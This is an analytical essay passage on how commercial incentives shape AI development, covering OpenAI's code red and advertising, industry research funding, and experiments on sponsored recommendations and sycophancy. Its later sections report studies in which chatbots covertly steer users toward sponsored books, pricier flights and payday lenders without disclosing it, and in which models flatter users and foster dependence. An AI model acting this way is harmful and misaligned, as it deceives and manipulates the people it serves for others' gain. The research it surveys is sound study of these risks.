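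OpenAI had good reason to worry about that product. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was colder than its predecessor, too cautious and less helpful with simple tasks. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and Google released Gemini 3 two weeks before the memo. ChatGPT was still ahead, with 800 million weekly users, but its lead was shrinking.

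Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" and said many other businesses do the same from time to time, Nusca (2025) reported in *What OpenAI’s ‘code red’ will accomplish*. He found this "quite refreshing" at a company with so many projects. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, said the team wanted to make it feel "more intuitive and personal". The Wall Street Journal, however, described Altman as taking sides between staff who wanted a popular consumer product and staff who cared more about research breakthroughs.

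Altman's decision to delay advertising suggests that OpenAI was competing for users and wasn't under pressure from investors. Google's history supports this reading. It declared a code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT became popular, and sped up its work on AI products. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released its chatbot a few months later, because the product still had many problems. Google could pay for this work from its search profits. Evidently, a company can change its priorities because it fears losing users, even when it doesn't need to raise money.

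But OpenAI did need to raise money. Goldman reported that the company was counting on another $100 billion and had to keep increasing its subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Investors are buying a share of future sales, so a large and loyal audience is worth more to them than a few months of advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, and by August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year. Even at that later rate, a two-month delay would have cost about $170 million, less than 0.2% of what the company hoped to raise.

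An investor who cared only about profit could therefore have given the same order as a manager who cared only about users. The code red is good evidence that competition can change a developer's priorities within days, but it doesn't show whether profit or concern for users motivated the change. A decision that helped users but reduced the company's expected profits would be a better test. The delays probably did modest harm, since OpenAI released a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026.

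### A goal defined by economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance at "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite this definition as an example of a trap they call the "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. They object that the definition reduces many considerations to an economic one. The definition can also make a choice about what society should want look like a technical specification.

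The definition leaves a lot out. A nanny's childcare is economically valuable work in the usual sense, but a parent's unpaid childcare isn't. If researchers used the definition to choose their projects, they would have no reason to help the parent except as a by-product of replacing the nanny.

On the other hand, "most" work includes nursing, teaching and translation, so a company couldn't reach the goal with a coding assistant alone. Investors may have liked the definition when they arrived, but pressure from them can't have produced it, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2018 and only set up a business that could take their money the following year.

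Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a historical example of the danger. For decades, most researchers neglected deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and is now the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. Industry meanwhile invested in expert systems, which follow rules written by hand. Commercial enthusiasm helped send the field in the wrong direction, but so did scientists who acted as gatekeepers against an unpopular idea, and a field without investors could have made the same mistake.

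They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Few people would object to that, but a manager can't use it to decide which of two projects should get the next thousand chips. A manager can use revenue to decide, which is probably one reason companies keep returning to it.

### Researchers who left

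Some researchers have said that commercial priorities contributed to their decision to resign. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team that studied how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

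Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Financial Times reported the next month that the company was concentrating on ChatGPT, and that staff who worked on anything other than large language models had trouble getting enough computing power. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

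Both accounts are about computing power, which executives have to ration, so they are more informative than general complaints about company culture. They don't necessarily contradict Chen, because a company can spend most of its computing power on foundational research and still refuse it to people with unfashionable ideas. Only OpenAI knows how it divides its computing power, so outsiders can't check.

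People who leave are also unrepresentative, and many stay in commercial AI. Leike joined Anthropic. Goldman wrote that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had gone to Meta or to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. They may have wanted better pay or more freedom, so the number of departures alone isn't evidence that commercial return is distorting research.

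### Company money and research topics

Studies of published papers cover far more researchers than a few resignations do. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) measured how much of the field had moved into companies. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of leading conference papers with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

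These figures show that companies had become able to influence the field, but not whether research topics changed as a result. Large models became too expensive for universities to build, so companies would have come to dominate this work even if they had chosen the same topics as the universities.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed the text of papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work before publication, to measure how varied the topics were. They found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing. Papers that involved companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence on later work. Company researchers specialized in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the ethics of AI and on applications such as health.

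One explanation is that deep learning worked better than the alternatives, so researchers who saw its results would have moved towards it no matter who paid them. The comparison with universities is weak evidence against this, because academics saw the same results and still studied a wider range of topics. But companies had more data and faster computers, which made deep learning a better choice for them than for universities. Klinger and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of commercial aims from that of better equipment.

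Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify each paper's declared funders. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

Company-funded papers had far more influence, if citations are a good measure of it. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12%, 4% and 2% of the papers in these groups, respectively, had a high citation impact, but these percentages aren't comparable because each group has a different citation threshold. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, and an h-index of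 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The 12% is therefore the share of company-funded papers with at least 570 citations, while the 4% is the share of public and non-profit papers with at least 893.

The relationship between funding and citations is also weaker than they suggest. They found a correlation of 0.133 and concluded that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

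Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded research as increasingly insular and biased towards recent work, but the differences are small. Company-funded papers cited one another 2% more than average, but papers with public or non-profit funding and papers without declared funding each cited their own group at rates even further above average. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for public and non-profit funding and 72% for papers without declared funding. The work that company-funded papers cited was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for papers without declared funding, a difference of about three months.

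Researchers with different funders were therefore drawing on similar work, which fits the idea that the whole field was converging on methods that worked. But the data may understate companies' influence, because a paper by Google employees may not acknowledge a funder and would then count as unfunded. The data also don't show whether company money changed what researchers did or went to people already doing successful work on topics the companies liked. To find out, someone would have to compare the same researchers' work before and after they received the money.

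Safety research is a more revealing case, because companies have to decide whether to investigate the harms of their own products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words connected with risks in real use. They divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

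Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these risks, but the universities' figure was only 6%. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, at 16% against 12%. The contrast is sharper for individual topics. These percentages follow from the counts that Strauss and colleagues give:

| Topic | Share of companies' papers | Share of universities' papers |
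|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| False statements and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice. They devoted a third as large a share to misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't customers. The economics of externalities would predict this pattern, but the comparison rests on only 24 company papers on errors and eight on misinformation. Medicine fits less well, because universities study it more even though hospitals could be paying customers. Perhaps this is simply because many universities have their own hospitals.

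Companies and universities paid equally little attention to persuasion, flattery and addiction, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Commercial incentives can't easily explain why universities neglected these subjects too. One possible reason is that only companies have the records of how people use their products, so academics often can't study these subjects.

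Strauss and colleagues think company research reflects financial motives as well as a philosophy that puts possible catastrophes from future AI ahead of the everyday harms of current products. Someone who holds that view could choose the same topics while working at a charity, and the study cannot measure the two influences separately.

It also covers only published work. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding research back for competitive reasons. Some of the missing studies of real-world harm may exist inside the companies. If so, commercial pressure may have limited who could use the research more than it limited whether the research was done.

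## What advertising rewards in a chatbot

Subscribers pay for a chatbot because it is worth the fee to them, while advertisers pay to reach users who might buy something. A company that depends on advertisers therefore earns more from a new feature only if it brings extra views, clicks or sales. The feature's value to users affects revenue only through those numbers, which is why critics say advertising rewards something other than benefit to the user (premise 3).

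### Two features in two different orders

Suppose an ad-funded company can build one of two features, which cost the same and would each have a million users. One explains medical letters and is worth $10 a year to each user. The other suggests gifts and is worth only $2 a year to each user, but it leads each of them to click one extra ad a year, for which an advertiser pays $4.

| | Medical letters | Gift finder |
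|---|---|---|
| Worth to users | $10 million | $2 million |
| Extra ad revenue | None | $4 million |
| Total | $10 million | $6 million |

The company would build the gift finder, although the medical feature does more good even when all the ad revenue is counted as a benefit. The figures are invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI also decided to keep ads away from conversations about health during its first tests, according to its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

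The medical feature could still earn something by attracting new users, who would see ads in other conversations. But ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2 a year for each weekly user, at the rates OpenAI reported in late 2026. Even if all one million users of the medical feature were new to ChatGPT, they would bring in half as much as the gift finder. A company that sold subscriptions would probably prefer the medical feature, because people would pay more for it, but the company would ignore anyone who couldn't afford the fee.

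The company's incentives also depend on how advertisers pay. If they pay for each view, the company gains from longer and more frequent visits, but if they pay for clicks or sales, it gains most from conversations with people about to buy something. By August 2026, advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns were bidding for clicks or other outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have more reason to encourage conversations about things people could buy than to make conversations longer.

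### From "last resort" to a $3 billion rate

Sam Altman described advertising as a last resort in 2024. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against it", and that October he said "I actively like Instagram ads", according to *ChatGPT ads are coming*, a post on Growl's company blog. OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026 and began showing them in the United States on February 9, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. By the end of August, OpenAI was selling ads in more than 40 countries to tens of thousands of advertisers.

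At that point it reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a big online shopping day on November 30.

An annualized rate projects a business's current earnings over a full year, so it doesn't measure how much the business has earned or whether the pace will last. Friar warned that the $3 billion figure came from a single peak day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That would mean OpenAI took in about $8 million in ad revenue that day, and it would reach $3 billion only if every day of the year brought in as much.

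Actual revenue so far is much smaller. If the annualized rate rose steadily from zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in late November, ads had earned about $640 million by then. That is less than 2% of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI expects to take in during 2026. In annualized terms, ads account for 4% of the company's revenue, or $2 billion out of about $50 billion.

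Advertisers may not be satisfied yet, either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. OpenAI cites an online retailer that got a threefold return on its ad spending over 28 days, though some of the retailer's customers might have bought without seeing the ads.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

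According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), an advertiser uses up to 280 characters to describe the conversations in which it wants its ad to appear. It also sets a maximum price, for example per click. OpenAI's system looks for ads that match the topic of the user's conversation and, depending on the user's settings, their past chats and responses to earlier ads. A custom language model uses several messages to work out what the user wants, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. This makes chatbots attractive to advertisers. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that people explain their needs in much more depth to a chatbot than in a single search query.

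The eligible ads then compete in what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If a luggage shop bids $5 with a score of 0.5 and a hotel bids $4 with a score of 0.9, the results are 2.5 and 3.6, so the hotel wins. It pays just enough to stay ahead of the luggage shop, about $2.78 (2.5 ÷ 0.9). The weighting gives users some protection from irrelevant ads, because an irrelevant advertiser has to bid much more to win, but a relevant ad can still offer a bad deal, such as an overpriced hotel.

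The winning ad is labeled and appears below the answer. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers don't see conversations, and that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Quartz reported in May 2026 that Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, said paid placements don't affect how the core model operates.

Anthropic has promised that Claude will have no ads or paid product placements. In *Claude is a space to think*, it argues that even ads outside the answers would give it a reason to maximize how long and how often people use Claude, though the most useful conversation may be short. It also warns that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

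Google, which already had a huge advertising business, shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. Its separate Gemini app still had no ads in the spring of 2026, Coinlive reported. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot assistant and keeps them separate from the answers (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). Perplexity, an AI search company, has abandoned advertising.

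### Can a chatbot change what people choose?

Critics claim that these ads appear beside answers, bias the answers, and change which capabilities companies develop. Each claim needs different evidence. The companies' announcements confirm that ads appear beside answers. Researchers have studied bias in experiments, though not with ChatGPT's ads.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

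| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

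The researchers measured detection by asking participants which books the system had favoured and calculating what share of those books were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot used persuasion without a warning, only 22% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The chatbots wrote longer and warmer descriptions of sponsored books, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Participants' choices were more closely associated with how the chatbots treated the other books. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. The five models were about equally persuasive.

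The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the warning and labels may still help a little. They didn't solve the problem, since more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

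Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference among the five conditions. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion condition and by about 3 points among people who had used the neutral chatbot. The drop of about 1 point among people who had used the search page wasn't significant.

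Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but their evidence is weak. Most participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Few can have cared much about their choice, and people who hardly care are probably easier to steer. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others on average. A real company might pay for promotion because its product is expensive or mediocre, and a buyer who followed the chatbot's advice would then be worse off in a way this experiment couldn't measure.

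### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would recommend a sponsored product that was clearly worse for the buyer. They had 23 models act as an assistant on a flight-booking site and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain sponsoring airlines. The assistant could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

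When a user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. They didn't lie about prices or flight times, but some left the price out.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would withhold help to benefit a sponsor. They encouraged the models to promote paid study services, then asked for help with a maths problem. Every model solved it, although many also mentioned a sponsor. But when a user in financial trouble asked for advice, nine of ten models recommended a sponsored payday lender at least 60% of the time. Payday lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lender, so models can follow a general instruction to promote sponsors and still refuse to recommend a harmful one.

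When told to serve only the customer, many models became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A booking site that wanted to treat its customers fairly would therefore have to check how its own assistant behaved.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten newer models whose weights anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten newer models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. These rates are uncertain because an AI model classified the replies. When two other models classified the same replies from the ten newer models, the rate was 65% with one and 71% with the other.

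They also report that their estimate of GPT-3.5's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, 0.81, closely matches the original estimate of 0.86. But their figure is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.81 means a probability of about 69%, while the original figures all lie between 0 and 1 and look like ordinary probabilities. If they are, the match is a coincidence. The broader finding that many models favour the sponsor doesn't depend on this match.

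GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently followed the suggestion to favour sponsors as long as the customer could afford it, and doesn't seem to have calculated what the booking site would earn. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80.

As a simple defence, Maier and colleagues recommend asking for a neutral comparison table before accepting a recommendation. Such a request cut the rate for the ten newer models from 47% to 1%, but it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so we can't tell how much the table helped. A request for the cheapest suitable flight, with no table, cut the rate to 2%. We can safely conclude only that models usually obey customers who ask for the lowest price, which doesn't help people who want advice on what to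 look for.

A company could also influence a recommendation through the questions its chatbot asks, without changing the answer directly. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) split a shopping assistant into two models. One asked the customer a question, and the other recommended a product without knowing the sponsor. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable and another has a longer battery life. If the assistant never asks about battery life, the recommendation may not take it into account.

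In 40 simulated cases, telling the first model that the platform would benefit from one product changed nothing. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the sponsored share from 40% to 70%. Because the customers were simulated, the size of the effect may not carry over to real shoppers. The result still suggests that a promise to keep ads out of answers should also cover the questions a chatbot asks.

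Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a company could bias a chatbot's recommendations with a few sentences of instructions, and that many users wouldn't notice. They don't show that OpenAI has done this. OpenAI's stated practice is closer to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment than to the persuasive ones, and the neutral chatbot had little effect on people's choices. Outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI follows this practice, because they don't see all the instructions and training behind ChatGPT's answers.

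### Do ads change which capabilities get built?

The effect on development matters most for the critics' larger argument but has the least evidence. If advertising steered development, OpenAI would put more effort into abilities that lead to purchases and less into those that don't. It has built things for advertisers, including the model that interprets users' intentions, a self-service system for buying ads and tools that track sales. It also plans to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways". The people who built these tools could have worked on something else, but the tools are weak evidence of what OpenAI trains its main models to do.

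OpenAI now prioritizes revenue over expanding its user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). This could increase advertisers' influence, but the extra revenue could just as well come from business customers, who already bring in far more than ads do.

Some of OpenAI's earlier decisions don't fit the claim. It put off advertising and shopping agents during the code red, and it released a health version of ChatGPT even though it planned to keep ads out of conversations about health. Ads made up about 4% of revenue, so the company had little reason to choose what to build based on them, but this could change if advertising keeps doubling every few months.

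Ads don't necessarily make a model much less capable. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. The indirect effects could be larger. A company that depends on frequent visits has more reason to tolerate sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

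### Do ads pay for free access?

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it lets people use ChatGPT without paying, or with fewer limits. This is a good argument in principle. Someone who values ChatGPT at $30 a year won't pay $96 for a year of Go, but would gain from a free version as long as its ads did them less than $30 of harm a year through annoyance and bad purchases. Many people could be in this position, since only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for a subscription.

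But free access came long before the ads. Investors and paying customers covered the cost of free users then, and they probably still cover most of it. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to $94 billion a year, and even ad revenue at the Cyber Monday rate would cover only about 3% of that. Ads may cover a larger share of the cost of serving free users, since much of the spending goes on training new models and serving businesses.

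The defence is more convincing as a claim about the future. Investors won't subsidize free users forever, and a company without ads might eventually have to set tighter limits. OpenAI already lets people on the free plan turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day, so ads do seem to fund some extra access. But they don't simply replace a fee, since customers on the Go plan pay $8 a month and still see ads.

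Google has offered its Gemini app without ads, but advertisers may still be helping to pay for it through Google's search ads, which brought in $77 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Coinlive.

Wu and colleagues doubt the access argument because they expect chatbots with ads to be much less useful than those without. Whether they are right depends on whether the ads affect the answers. In their flight example, a customer who followed the sponsored recommendation would pay about $750 extra, enough for almost eight years of Go subscriptions. But a labelled ad below an unbiased answer takes only a moment of most people's attention.

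Even if the answers stay unbiased, ads give a company more reason to serve some people than others. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people with money to spend, so a new user in a poor country may bring in little revenue, however much ChatGPT helps them. Ads can make it worthwhile to give that person access if the computing is cheap enough, but they give the company little reason to improve the chatbot in a language that few wealthy customers speak.

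## Training on user approval and engagement

Developers find out what users like and train their models to do more of it, which explains sycophancy better than advertising does. Sycophancy publicly embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025, more than nine months before the company put its first ads in ChatGPT.

### How approval becomes a reward

Users show approval when they press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two answers side by side, or come back the next day. Developers can use the side-by-side choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts the answer people will choose. Its predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the preference model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

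chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training can turn a fairly small majority preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. The formula then gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.405 higher. Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting from its original behaviour. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58. Unless something else in the reward favoured frankness, a model that flattered people half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterwards, even though people prefer the frank answer 40% of the time.

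Return visits are harder to use as a reward, because a user may come back for reasons unrelated to any particular answer. But a company can use them to choose between versions of a model. In an A/B test, it gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things the company checks in these tests. If a company keeps releasing whichever version people use most, its models will become more engaging even if engagement isn't part of the training reward.

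All of this can happen without advertisers. A company that sells subscriptions needs people to renew, and people tend to renew what they enjoy. A flat fee weakens the incentive to prolong conversations, since each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue, but the company still has an incentive to please its users. In his "code red" memo, for example, Altman asked for better use of user signals while putting advertising on hold.

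### What people choose and what they later endorse

Suppose a man is angry that his sister missed their father's birthday, and asks a chatbot to check a text message that calls her selfish. The chatbot could tell him his anger is justified and sharpen the wording, or it could ask whether he knows why she wasn't there and suggest that he call her. That evening he prefers the first answer and gives it a thumbs-up. A month later he has learned that she was in hospital, the two of them aren't speaking, and he wishes he had got the second answer. His reflective preference is the opposite of his momentary preference, and the developer only has a record of the momentary one.

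Reflection is fallible. If the sister had forgotten, as she does every year, he might be glad he sent the message. People also judge advice by how things happened to turn out. Still, his later opinion is usually the better guide to his interests, because he knows more by then.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of preference differ in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those the tool flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them,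 with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Claude carries no ads, so the same tension evidently exists in a product people pay for directly. But the data don't show how common regret is. The tool mostly identified a potential for harm, and many users who pressed thumbs-up may have been just as happy with the answer a month later. People who rate answers may also differ from other users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

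On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

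Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone, but none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release checks included no test for it. The company released the new version on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B results, despite the expert testers' unease.

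By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

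The ratings probably missed the problem in part because users rate one answer at a time. A compliment on a business plan is pleasant, but someone who sees the chatbot call every plan brilliant learns that the compliment was worthless, and a rating of a single answer doesn't reflect that.

The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can produce sycophancy, although OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It is weaker evidence that the pursuit of revenue was the cause, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure approval, and a charity that trained its chatbot on them could have made the same mistake. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, which would be odd if it had wanted the flattery for commercial reasons.

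### Experiments on flattery

Other models flatter people too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. On ordinary personal questions, the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions about 48% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

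They then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that endorsed their behaviour and others got one that disapproved. Participants with the endorsing version came away about 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends than those with the disapproving one. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again.

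Cheng and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the difference between them caused these effects. But they tested no neutral version, so some of the gap may have come from people reacting to criticism rather than to flattery. Their conclusion that sycophancy "drives engagement" also goes further than their data, because participants only said whether they would come back.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week trial with 1,364 American participants. Participants got a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

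By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people or feel any better understood by them. The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is small and wasn't one of the main outcomes, so it needs confirmation, but it would matter a great deal if it held for hundreds of millions of users.

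In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have got what they wanted, since comfort has some value, but a developer would be wrong to treat their choice as a judgment of the advice's quality.

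### Companion chatbots and loneliness

A chatbot can be affectionate without being sycophantic, so the effects of companionship need to be tested separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an open model, Llama 3.1, warmer or colder by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest version joked, described feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of warmth, and each participant talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

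In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warmer versions more helpful, yet they became more attached to them, were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and became more interested in having AI companions in future. A month of these conversations brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

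Developers typically train on short-term ratings, which Kirk and colleagues conclude overstate how much people will like a warm model later. Even at the start, people preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one. A developer who paid attention to long-term ratings would therefore have some reason to limit its model's warmth.

Surveys are much less informative about cause. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). AI friendship might make people lonelier, or lonely people might be more likely to seek an AI friend. Something else, such as a move to a new city, could lead to both. The researchers say they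 can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

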